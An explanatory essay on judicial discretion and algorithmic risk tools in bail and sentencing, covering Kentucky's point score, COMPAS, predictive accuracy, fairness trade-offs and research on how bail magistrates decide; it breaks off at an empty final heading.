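# Judicial discretion and algorithmic tools in sentencing and civil cases: the case for and against

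## What judicial discretion is and what the tools tell a judge

Judicial discretion is a judge's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes based on the particular case. Judges use it when they set bail, fix a prison term, divide a separating couple's property or order one side of a lawsuit to pay the other's costs. In some courts, they now make these decisions with the help of a decision-support tool, which is any software that gives a judge a score, recommendation, comparison or draft but does not make the decision. Such tools predate the current interest in AI. Kentucky has scored the risk posed by arrested people since 1976, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can answer legal questions and draft decisions, reached the courts only in the 2020s.

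Part of the dispute over algorithmic tools is an old dispute about discretion itself. In *Discretion*, an essay the Harvard Law Review printed in 2013, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed questions he thought had to come first, including what discretion is, which values it threatens and which it maintains. To know whether a score takes discretion away, we first have to find where in a judge's work the discretion lies.

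### Facts, standards and the final choice

In *The Discretion of the Judge*, the English judge Lord Justice Bingham defined judicial discretion narrowly. He argued that a judge has no discretion in finding facts, because the task is much like a historian's, deciding where the truth lies in conflicting evidence. Nor does a judge have discretion in ruling on the law. Discretion begins once the facts and the law are settled and the judge must still choose between orders, penalties or remedies by asking what is fair and just in the case. Bingham found the weighing of factors harder to classify. Reasonable judges differ about how much a factor should count, so appeal courts are slow to interfere, but he thought pure discretion probably arises only when the judge strikes the final balance.

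How much a judge weighs the facts depends on whether the law is a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the outcome once the court finds the facts the rule specifies, while a standard, such as reasonableness, leaves the judge to weigh the facts.

One section of the U.S. Code, *Imposition of a sentence*, contains both a standard and a rule for federal sentencing. The standard requires a court to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve certain purposes. Under the rule, which covers some drug offences, a judge may disregard the statutory minimum sentence if five conditions hold, including a cap of four criminal-history points, no violence or weapons, and truthful disclosure to the government by the time of the sentencing hearing. A defendant with too many points cannot use this route, even if the rest of the case is sympathetic.

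*GLJ v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2023), decided by the High Court of Australia, is a civil example. In 2020 a woman sued a Catholic diocese over a sexual assault that she said a priest had committed in 1968. Until 2016 a limitation period would have barred the claim after a fixed number of years. The New South Wales parliament abolished that rule for child abuse, so the diocese relied on a standard instead and asked the courts to stop the case, arguing that no fair trial was possible. The priest and nearly every senior person who could have given evidence for the diocese had died. The trial judge thought a fair trial was still possible, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the High Court sent the case to trial.

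The High Court added that none of these judges had been exercising a discretion. It held that a decision is discretionary where more than one answer is legally open. Whether a trial can be fair has only one right answer, even though a judge must make a value judgement to reach it, and the court called such a decision "evaluative". On appeal, a higher court can correct an evaluative decision simply for being wrong, but it must find an error of principle before it disturbs a discretionary one. Still, three courts considered the same undisputed facts and reached two different answers. In practice a standard leaves a judge a good deal of room even when the decision is not classed as discretionary, and a tool can affect how the judge applies the standard as well as the final choice of order.

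### What a sentencing judge has to balance

Within the limits set by legislation, a sentencing judge chooses between prison and a sentence served in the community, sets its length, and may add restrictions such as electronic tagging or a referral for treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the four traditional grounds for punishment: retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. The federal statute applies these grounds by requiring the sentence to reflect the seriousness of the offence and provide just punishment, deter crime, protect the public from the defendant, and provide needed training or treatment.

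These aims often conflict. A persistent shoplifter with a drug habit is likely to steal again, but the offence is minor, and treatment may do more good than prison. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. It is relevant mainly to protecting the public and has no bearing on how much punishment the theft deserves.

The law also limits which aims a judge may pursue. In *Esteras v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a judge deciding whether to revoke supervised release, the period of conditions that can follow a prison term, may not consider retribution for the original offence. The aims of bail are narrower still. The judge is supposed to set the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's return to court and the safety of the public, so a forecast of misconduct addresses most of what the judge must decide. At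 sentencing it addresses only part of the decision, which limits how far results from bail courts apply to sentencing.

### From a bare score to a draft judgment

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) places decision systems on a spectrum, from people deciding without an algorithm to a formula determining the outcome. Court tools fall in between, giving the judge either a prediction alone or a prediction with a recommendation. A prediction estimates what a person will do, while a recommendation advises an action, such as "release" or "detain". Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable to turn a prediction into a recommendation, so the same prediction is consistent with many different recommendations.

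Most risk scores are based on fairly simple arithmetic. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on criminal risk assessment and found that courts mostly rely on older statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail tool, adds up whole-number weights for nine factors. Even COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker discloses little about it, seems to behave roughly like a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working system that uses more advanced machine learning, and it served Pennsylvania's parole board.

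Other tools compare a case with past ones. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* describes Amica, an Australian service for separating couples. Amica suggests how to divide a couple's property based on their circumstances, the agreements that similar couples reached and how courts generally handle such disputes. It advises the parties, but a judge with the same comparison would learn what other people thought was a fair outcome, which no risk score contains.

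A language model can go further and contribute to the reasoning itself by searching for authorities, summarising the file, or drafting an order. In 2023 a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India consulted ChatGPT on a bail matter and disclosed it, explaining that it was used for context on bail law and not on the merits. The Commission warns that a summary that omits a relevant fact, or emphasises an immaterial one, may shape the decision indirectly, and the judge then has no number or recommendation to disagree with.

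### How a point score works: Kentucky, 2011 to 2013

Kentucky's bail instrument is a useful example because all of its questions and weights are public. Officials in the state's pretrial service fitted a statistical model to their own court records to find which facts were associated with rearrest or a missed court date, then turned the result into twelve yes-or-no questions. McKay reproduces the version used from March 2011 to mid-2013.

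| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 |
| No verified, sufficient means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
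| Prior misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Suppose a defendant picks up a new charge while another case is pending (7 points), has misdemeanour convictions (2), once missed a court date on a misdemeanour (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). The total is 13, which is moderate. If the pretrial officer cannot verify that the defendant has enough to live on, the total rises to 14, which is high. Surprisingly, someone on parole for a felony, with a violent felony on record and a new Class A felony charge, could score as little as 4 and count as low risk.

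The judge saw none of this. Within 24 hours of the booking, an officer telephoned the judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points behind it, so the judge could not distinguish a total of 6 from a total of 13, which fell in the same level, or know that totals in different levels could be as close as 13 and 14.

In June 2011 the legislature began recommending release without money bail for anyone scored as low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason on the phone, and a phrase like "flight risk" was enough. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone, with no change in the scoring, raised release without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

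A cutoff is the score at which a tool's category or recommendation changes. Setting it is the clearest policy choice in a point score, and it makes part of the judge's choice in advance for every case. About 90 per cent of Kentucky cases scored low or moderate, while judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have applied to scores below 4. The state applied it to scores below 14. Court records could not have settled which cutoff was right, because the choice depends on how many missed court dates and new offences a state will accept to keep people out of jail.

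### Why a good prediction may not improve a decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer some simple notation for what goes on when a judge has a score to hand. Write X for the recorded facts, such as age, charge and criminal history. Write U for private information, the facts that the judge can see and that never enter the tool, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Y is the outcome that both are trying to predict, for instance a rearrest, and D is the judge's decision. Then:

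- the tool's prediction of Y = f(X)
- the judge's prediction of Y = g(X, U, noise)

Here f and g represent how the tool and the judge turn information into a forecast. Noise covers cues that move the judge but carry little information, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner. More broadly, noise is unwanted variation in decisions on similar cases, between judges or by one judge over time. In the formula, the tool's advantage is consistency and the judge's is U. In practice, U is hard to tell from noise, because a judge who believes in a defendant's remorse has usually inferred it from the defendant's manner. Bingham quotes a fellow judge, Lord Wilberforce, who saw little scientific basis for the belief that judges can tell from demeanour who is telling the truth.

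The notation separates three questions that people tend to confuse: how close f(X) comes to Y, whether it comes closer than the judge's own prediction, and whether D is better when the judge has the score. A tool can predict well without improving decisions, because it may add nothing to what the judge already knew or the judge may ignore it. Overrides can help or hurt, depending on whether they bring in U or noise. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

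The tool may also predict the wrong thing. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, points out that some American statutes concern the risk of a violent act, while many instruments predict any offence or count simple assaults as violence. Many forecasts cover several years, though pretrial detention and many sentences are much shorter. The law also often requires judges to decide whether something milder than custody would be enough, and a score based on fixed facts such as past convictions is little help with that decision.

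Researchers who compare judges with tools face two further problems. The first, which economists call the omitted payoff problem, is that sentencing judges care about more than the risk of reoffending, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk person for a grave crime has not necessarily misjudged the risk. The second, the selective labels problem, is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done outside. For example, a judge might jail thirty of a hundred defendants with identical records because of threats that appear in no database. If the seventy who go free reoffend at a rate of 10 per cent, assuming the same rate for the thirty would be a mistake and would make the judge look needlessly harsh.

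The usual measure of how well the tools predict is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If fewer than 5 per cent of a group reoffend, a tool that always predicts good behaviour is right more than 95 per cent of the time, but it is useless because it identifies no reoffenders.

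Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, searched for tests of eleven common sentencing tools on new groups of offenders. In the sixteen studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement from a tool's developers, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Even at 0.75, a tool comparing someone who reoffended with someone who didn't would rank the wrong person as higher risk about one time in four. Fourteen of the sixteen studies also had a high risk of bias, so these figures are less reliable than they look.

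An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool can rank fairly well and still overstate everybody's risk. Calibration is whether the stated risks match what happens, for example whether about 30 in 100 people given a 30 per cent risk reoffend. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review reported it, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other the ratio was 1.3, though the true ratio could have been 1. A judge deciding whether someone is dangerous enough to imprison needs to know the actual level of risk, and the published evidence is thinnest on that point.

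### Signs that discretion has narrowed

A judge can keep the legal power to override a tool but stop using that power, so evidence on whether tools reduce discretion has to come from what judges do.

Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points, on either side of a cutoff, were nearly alike. If judges treat those two groups very differently, but treat people with 12 and 13 points much the same, the label probably explains the difference. A jump at the cutoff proves little by itself, because other things may change at the same score, so Albright compared the jump before and after the recommendation took effect.

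Overrides may also become rare. They are easy to count, but a judge who follows the advice in nearly every case may simply agree with it. The count is easier to interpret when there is some record of what the same judges did without the tool.

The reasons judges give may also show whether they exercised discretion. Legal Action Group's *Issues of judgment*, a guide for tribunals, treats explanation as part of exercising judgement: a tribunal that weighs several factors has to explain how it did so. If judges explain unlike cases with the same stock phrase, or only repeat the tool's category, they may not have weighed the factors. But busy courts used stock phrases long before they had software, so these explanations also have to be compared with earlier practice.

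The most telling sign is that private information stops affecting decisions, so two people with the same recorded facts get the same decision whatever else the judge learned about them. This sign is also the hardest to detect, because private information (U) is by definition missing from the data. Angelova and colleagues partly addressed this problem by searching the case reports for details that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness or an out-of-state address, and checking which of them helped predict the judges' decisions. If such details stopped predicting decisions after a tool arrived, judges would have stopped acting on them. That would not always make decisions worse. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were especially likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, and having such an address poorly predicted who would misbehave.

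## Arguments for and against risk scores at sentencing

The case for giving judges more guidance at sentencing owes much to Marvin Frankel, who became an American federal judge in November 1965 and passed his first sentence within a week or two. In a retrospective on his book *Criminal Sentences* (1973), Frankel (1986) recalled that law school had not prepared him for sentencing and that hardly any of his colleagues knew more about it. A convicted bank robber could get anything from no prison to 25 years, and judges had fewer rules for choosing that sentence than for setting damages for minor car damage. Frankel soon concluded that the sentence depended more on the judge than on the robbery or the robber.

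### From Frankel's complaint to a risk score

Frankel believed that similar offenders who commit similar crimes should get similar sentences, whichever judge hears the case. If the law sets a wide range and offers no guidance within it, the judge's own outlook will decide much of the sentence. He therefore proposed that a commission write guidelines, subject to the legislature's approval, that set roughly how much each consideration counts. Several states and Congress later adopted the idea. Under his proposal, sentences for the same crime could still vary with the defendant's personal characteristics, but the weight given to those characteristics would no longer depend on the judge's tastes.

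Later evidence supports his premise about judges. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that different magistrates in Harris County, Texas, reached the same result in closely matched bail cases only about 55 per cent of the time.

Frankel wanted guidance on everything that goes into a sentence, but a risk score standardises only the forecast, so his argument doesn't show that judges need risk scores. Given the same high score, one judge may see a reason for a longer prison term and another a reason for drug treatment. If judges differ mainly in how they rank the aims of punishment, a shared forecast will do little to reduce the disparity between their sentences.

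Noonan's *Power, Knowledge, and Relationships Within the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* quotes Judge Jed Rakoff, who thought it a basic flaw of the federal guidelines that they pick a few arbitrary factors out of a complex case and give them equally arbitrary weights. This criticism applies only partly to risk scores, since their makers can derive the weights from what past offenders went on to do. But those weights are only good for forecasting, and data on reoffending cannot show how many months an extra point of risk should add to a prison sentence.

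### Judges predict danger anyway

The law requires a sentencing judge to protect the public, so the judge must predict what the defendant will do next. Without a tool, that prediction rests on impressions the judge may never state. Defenders of risk scores therefore argue that a score replaces a hidden and probably worse forecast with an open one. Garrett and Monahan (2020) recount in *Judging Risk* that risk was central to American criminal sentencing until the mid-1970s, when states turned towards retribution, and that it came back as states looked for ways to imprison fewer people.

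This argument assumes that the score changes only the forecast, which may be wrong. *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, argues that judges may hesitate to put much weight on a danger they cannot measure, and that a score removes this hesitation because it looks precise and scientific. A judge who used to sentence mainly on the seriousness of the crime may then start to sentence on risk. The forecast could improve while the judge gives less weight to the other factors judges are supposed to consider under the law.

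Defenders also say that people can challenge a stated score but not a judge's hunch. A defendant can point out that one of the convictions counted belongs to somebody else, and researchers can check the forecasts against what happened. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* requires the state's sentencing commission to publish the racial impact of its tool after the first year and to test the tool again every three years, while judges' hunches get no such regular testing. Being open to challenge is probably the best argument for scores, but it applies only where the formula is public and the defence has time to examine it.

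### Does a score judge the individual?

Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, said in 2014 that using group data to make a decision about an individual "can result in fundamental unfairness". The objection is that a sentence should respond to the individual defendant, but a risk score is only the average result for people who share a few recorded facts with that defendant. A defendant named Eric Loomis made this argument to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which rejected his challenge in 2016.

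A group's reoffending rate does not show which of its members will reoffend. In its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing reported on about 46,000 offenders, whom the tool divided into two nearly equal groups. Within three years, 15 per cent of the low-risk group and 52 per cent of the high-risk group had reoffended. The tool clearly separated the two groups, but a judge who treated everyone in the high-risk group as a future offender would have been wrong in 48 per cent of cases.

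The Commission replied that the 52 per cent figure was incomplete, because 77 per cent of those who did reoffend had been in the high-risk group. Both figures are correct. The 77 per cent is the share of reoffenders the tool identified in advance, which matters to someone planning a prison system. A sentencing judge knows a defendant's risk label but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the 52 per cent is the relevant figure.

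A judge's own prediction generalises from other people no less than a risk score does. If a judge expects a young man with no job and three previous thefts to steal again, that expectation comes from other young men with similar records, whom the judge remembers imperfectly. The same applies to information that only the judge has, such as signs of remorse, because remorse is a reason for optimism only if remorseful people tend to reoffend less.

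Manchanda and colleagues offer some evidence that judges do generalise. They tried to reproduce magistrates' bail rulings with small decision trees, which reach an answer through at most five questions about details like age and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree matched at least 85 per cent of the rulings. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers first set aside the rulings that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases. The magistrates also refused to release defendants without money bail in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would have done fairly well. And a tree can match a ruling without describing how the magistrate reached it. Some of the unexplained rulings depended on details that magistrates mentioned but the data lacked.

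A narrower form of the objection still holds, because judges, who also generalise, can consider facts during a hearing that a score leaves out. If a burglar with ten convictions has since lost the use of his legs, any judge will see that the convictions now mean less, while a point score will still count them in full. The more basic complaint, that it is wrong to imprison people longer for what others like them have done, applies as much to a judge's hunch as to a score, so anyone who holds that view should oppose all sentencing based on predicted danger.

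### Risk is one aim among several

Defenders of risk scores concede that a score helps with only one aim of sentencing, public protection, and reply that the judge can still weigh the others. That reply is sound, but a high score is not a complete guide even to public protection.

Risk scores estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, but not how much each possible sentence would change that likelihood. One offender might have a 60 per cent risk that no available sentence would change, while another has a 40 per cent risk that a treatment order would halve. The first has the higher score, but if there is only one treatment place, giving it to the second prevents more crime. The score may also mislead if prison makes some people more likely to offend later. A tool that estimated the effect of each sentence would be more useful but much harder to build, because nobody can observe the same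 person serving two different sentences.

### Whether advice stays advisory

The most common defence of risk scores is that they are only advice, so a judge who disagrees can depart from them and no discretion is lost. The premise is legally correct, but the argument leaves out the burden that departing from a score places on the judge.

A risk score can influence a judge through anchoring or automation bias. In anchoring, a first figure, even an arbitrary one, becomes the reference point for later judgements. In automation bias, the judge accepts the machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. *Young and Dangerous* suggests that a judge begins with the sentence the case seems to deserve and then shifts it towards the score. If so, a judge who settles on a provisional sentence before seeing the score may shift it less, because that sentence acts as an anchor. A risk score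 is also an indirect anchor, because the judge must convert a category or percentage into months.

The other drawback of risk scores is that judges can be blamed for leniency after a high score. If a judge gives community sentences to 100 offenders like those in Pennsylvania's high-risk group, about 52 will reoffend, on the Commission's figures, and each of their files will contain a warning that the judge disregarded. If the judge imprisons all 100 instead, about 48 will serve time that public safety did not require, but no one will be able to identify them. Following a high score is therefore safer for the judge's reputation than departing from it. Being severe despite a low score carries almost no such risk. A low score can also encourage leniency, because the judge can point to it if the offender reoffends. Whether a tool makes sentences harsher overall may depend on how many people it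 puts in each category.

Albright found that recommendations based on risk scores changed many decisions in Kentucky's bail courts, even though judges could easily override them. In Harris County, by contrast, Garrett and Monahan report that judges departed from recommendations for release as much as 66 per cent of the time. Both sets of recommendations favoured release, so fear of blame cannot explain the difference by itself, and local habits must matter too. Reviewing the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The evidence does not support the fear that judges simply obey the scores, but it does not show that every judge weighs them freely either.

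To address the worry about labels, Pennsylvania's commission proposed in 2019 to remove the risk category from the form the judge sees. If an offender's score was unusually high or low, the form would instead carry a recommendation for a fuller report on the offender's risks and needs, worded the same way in both cases. This reduces the label's influence, but it also weakens the argument that an open score is easy to challenge, because a lawyer would first have to work out the score from the published scale.

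### Biased records and secret formulas

A tool's makers usually want to predict crime, but they can count only arrests and convictions. Suppose that in each of two districts, 20 in every 100 people commit another drug offence. Police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The records will show 10 repeat offenders per 100 people in the first district and 5 in the second, and a tool fitted to those records will rate residents of the first as twice as risky.

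Leaving race or address out of a risk score does not remove bias, because other facts can stand in for them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so adding points for youth raises black defendants' scores more on average. Defenders of the scores can fairly reply that judges read the same criminal records, shaped by the same policing. The score is therefore no worse than the judge on this point, but it expresses the bias as a number and spreads it to every court that uses the tool.

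The secrecy objection applies only to some tools. The best known is COMPAS, whose maker names the facts behind the score but not their weights. A defendant can correct a wrong fact but has no way of arguing that the tool gives a correct one too much weight. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, tried to work out the weights for the tool's violence score by measuring how much of the variation in scores each fact could explain among 4,020 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57 per cent, while all the criminal history variables together, including the current charge, explained about 20 per cent. An 18-year-old's score was on average twice a 40-year-old's.

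Part of the effect of age may come from factors missing from the data, such as unemployment, which is more common among the young. The paper argues that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. It also reports that age mattered less in the tool's score for general reoffending, where it explained 27 per cent.

The secrecy of COMPAS's formula is a strong objection to using it, but a weak reason to prefer unaided judges, whose reasoning can be just as hard to see. Researchers can work out roughly which factors drive a secret formula, and Manchanda and colleagues did much the same for magistrates' decisions. Both projects needed thousands of records, however, and a defendant awaiting sentence has only their own. Courts can avoid the problem of secret formulas by using tools with published weights, as Kentucky did.

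### Why measures of equal treatment conflict

People who agree that a tool should treat groups equally may still disagree about what that requires. One standard is that a given risk label should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Another is that people who would not reoffend should have the same chance of being labeled high risk, whatever their group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards.

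Here is an invented example. Each group has 1,000 people, and 400 of group A will reoffend, compared with 300 of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 500 people | 250 people |
| Reoffend despite or after a high-risk label | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low-risk label | 500 people | 750 people |
| Reoffend after a low-risk label | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Would stay out of trouble but get a high-risk label | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
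| Will reoffend but get a low-risk label | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

By the first measure, the tool treats the groups equally, because a high-risk label means a 60 per cent risk of reoffending in both and a low-risk label means 20 per cent. By the second it does not, because people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in group A. Group A has more people labelled high-risk, and 40 per cent of them would not have reoffended. It therefore has more false alarms, among a smaller number of people who would not have reoffended.

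The tool's makers could lower group A's false alarm rate to 14 per cent by moving about 285 of its people, chosen at random, from high risk to low risk. But then about 35 per cent of group A's low-risk people would reoffend, compared with 20 per cent of group B's, so a judge would see the same "low risk" label on people with quite different risks. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that, except in very special circumstances, equal false alarm rates require this kind of mismatch when the groups' underlying reoffending rates differ.

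The public dispute over COMPAS was largely about which measure of fairness to use. The news organisation ProPublica complained that the tool gave false alarms much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Its maker responded that its labels predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true. The same conflict would arise if judges made these predictions in their heads, but nobody would have the figures to show it.

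Having a risk label mean the same thing for every group is the more useful kind of equality for a judge deciding how much supervision someone needs. It is a less persuasive reason for extra punishment, because people wrongly labeled high risk spend extra months in prison. And if policing has inflated one group's recorded rate of offending, the label does not mean the same thing for every group.

A third idea is to ignore group membership, but this can overstate one group's risk. In Pennsylvania's data, 35 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women reoffended, and the tool gave men an extra point. When the Commission tried removing the point and adjusting the cutoffs, the share of women in the high-risk category rose from 7.9 to 14 per cent, while nothing changed for men. The Commission kept the point, which avoided overstating the danger posed by women but raised every man's score because he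 was male.

### Two burglars, aged 20 and 45

The same fact can raise an offender's risk and lower their blame. Youth is the clearest example. American courts often treat it as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive, more easily led and more likely to change. Their impulsiveness also makes them more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Slobogin compared how several tools treat youth and criminal record. The second column below shows how many more points an 18-year-old gets than an otherwise similar 50-year-old.

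| Tool | Extra points for being 18 | Points for a criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tool used after conviction | 2 | 2 for three to six prior arrests |
| Static-99, for sexual offences | 2 | 1 for any prior conviction for non-sexual violence |
| Virginia's tool for fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 for three or more adult felony convictions |
| Public Safety Assessment, for bail | 2 | 2 for three or more violent convictions |

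Suppose that Lee, who is 20, and Graham, who is 45, each break into a shop at night and take goods of the same value. Each has one earlier conviction for theft. A hypothetical tool gives both men 2 points for the conviction and 1 for the burglary, and gives Lee another 5 for his age. Lee's total of 8 counts as high risk and Graham's 3 as low. In past cases, 55 per cent of people with Lee's score reoffended within three years, compared with 25 per cent of people with Graham's. The judge thinks the burglary deserves 12 months for an ordinary adult and 9 for someone as immature as Lee.

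A judge who follows the score might send Lee to prison for 15 months and give Graham, who is more to blame, a community sentence. Lee then serves six months more than the judge thinks he deserves, entirely because he is 20. The public is protected from Lee for those six extra months, but he will still be in his early twenties when he comes out, an age when offending is common.

The label itself can also mislead judges. Stevenson and Slobogin imagine an 18-year-old facing a marijuana charge and a 40-year-old facing an assault charge who has previous convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. They think the two could well get the same COMPAS violence score. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character in both. Lee's youth would then become a reason to condemn him rather than a reason for leniency. The judge might deny him the three-month reduction and also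 add time for danger, without realising that both decisions came from his age.

Ignoring the score also has drawbacks. Suppose the judge gives Lee 9 months and Graham 12. That respects their relative blame, but among 100 pairs like them, 55 of the younger men and 25 of the older ones would be expected to reoffend. The judge would be releasing the riskier group first, and imprisoning the older men even though a community sentence might have been safe enough for most of them. The judge would also still know that Lee is 20. Without any tool, courts have treated youth as a reason for both lighter and heavier sentences, and a judge's private guess about young men could be worse than the tool's estimate.

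The judge could instead use blame to set the longest acceptable sentence and risk to choose a sentence within that limit. Lee's limit would be 9 months, perhaps with part of it served under close supervision in the community, while Graham could have a community sentence with fewer conditions. Lee would still face more supervision because of his age, but he would not spend extra months in prison for it. To do this, the judge has to know what produced the score, and Stevenson and Slobogin propose telling judges which factors influenced it most. Lee's judge would then learn that 5 of Lee's 8 points came from being 20, but would still have to decide how much leniency his age deserves.

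## How judges decide without a tool

If a judge already decides most cases on a few recorded facts, a score based on the same facts displaces little judgement. Most of the evidence on how judges decide comes from bail courts, because a bail ruling is close to a yes-or-no choice and a busy court makes thousands of them a year.

Even without an algorithmic tool, judges rarely decide without any advice. In New York, they received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. In Harris County, Texas, pretrial staff gave magistrates a report and a recommendation. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures announced in *Data Driven Tool Gives Harris County Judges New Way* that the county had also introduced the Public Safety Assessment, but it is unclear whether magistrates still saw its scores in the years discussed here. The records from both places are therefore a baseline for judges who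 receive limited advice.

### Short rules in Harris County

Harris County magistrates mostly set misdemeanour bail from a price list, in hearings that lasted a minute or two, until a legal settlement changed the system in 2019. The ODonnell Monitor (2026), which tracks compliance with the settlement, reports that most people arrested for misdemeanours now go free without a bail hearing. Cases that raise safety concerns, such as family violence or repeated drink-driving, still go before a magistrate. The magistrate either grants a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or sets secured bail. To set secured bail, the magistrate must find clear and convincing evidence that the defendant may flee or endanger the public. Magistrates have to judge whether the evidence meets that standard, which gives them real discretion.

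Manchanda and colleagues, two of whom help monitor the settlement, analysed 22,361 of these rulings, which 21 magistrates made between 2020 and January 2025. They wanted to find the rulings that no simple rule could explain. For each magistrate, they listed every small decision tree that scored within 1 per cent of the best, which gave seven trees for one magistrate and 1,188 for another. They called a ruling unexplained only if every tree on the magistrate's list got it wrong. They used many trees because quite different ones can match the same rulings almost equally well. For one magistrate, one good tree used age, while another used medical conditions but not age. If a single tree gets a ruling wrong, that may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong tree.

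About 18 per cent of all rulings were unexplained. Short rules, set out as decision trees, described most magistrates' remaining rulings well, even on a measure that gives grants and refusals equal weight. Always predicting refusal would score only 50 per cent on this measure. One magistrate's tree scored 93 per cent, while the tree for a magistrate who was harder to describe scored 75 per cent. These scores partly answer the worry that the trees did well only because most cases ended in refusal.

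Older research has similar findings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule with just two factors best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants, and a later study that found the same pattern in two British courts. Civil judges may also rely on only a few factors. American federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but only two seem to affect the result: how similar the marks are and how close the goods are.

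The Harris County magistrates followed different rules. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of past warrants for 19, but the other important facts varied. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most informative facts for 12 magistrates. This does not prove bias, because race may stand in for facts missing from the data. For two of the magistrates, the decision trees predicted opposite decisions in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

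To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues matched each case with two similar ones, one before the same magistrate and one before a different magistrate. Similar cases got the same result about 76 per cent of the time from the same magistrate and about 55 per cent of the time from different ones. The researchers treat 50 per cent as random guessing, but that is too low a benchmark for the 76 per cent figure. If magistrates refuse a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases, two cases picked at random will match about 71 per cent of the time, mostly because both end in refusal. A magistrate who refuses nearly everyone will therefore look consistent even without weighing the facts of each case. The 55 per cent figure is below 71 per cent, perhaps because the comparison counted every pair of magistrates equally, however few cases they had heard. The gap between the 76 and 55 per cent figures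 is better evidence that the choice of magistrate matters, though differences in caseloads may explain some of it.

### What the unexplained rulings contained

The researchers read the paperwork for 100 unexplained rulings and found a reason for every one. Some were recording errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. Others depended on events outside the county. In one case, the magistrate knew that the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, but the data did not include this.

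The remaining rulings depended on details of the case. Two men were charged with family assault, a Class A misdemeanour. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and did not get one. A tool that records only the charge would treat the two cases the same.

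Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise, but the severity of an assault is private information. They don't say how many of the 100 rulings fell into each group, so the share that depended on such details is unknown. The check also covered only unexplained rulings, and magistrates may have noticed equally striking details in the other cases but ruled as usual.

Still, the results suggest that these magistrates used discretion in two ways. They responded to details missing from the records, and each had a general policy, for instance on how much youth should count. A tool could reduce both uses of discretion. Decisions would then respond less to the individual case, but one public policy would mostly replace the magistrates' 21 private ones, which is close to what Frankel wanted.

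### The New York bail simulation

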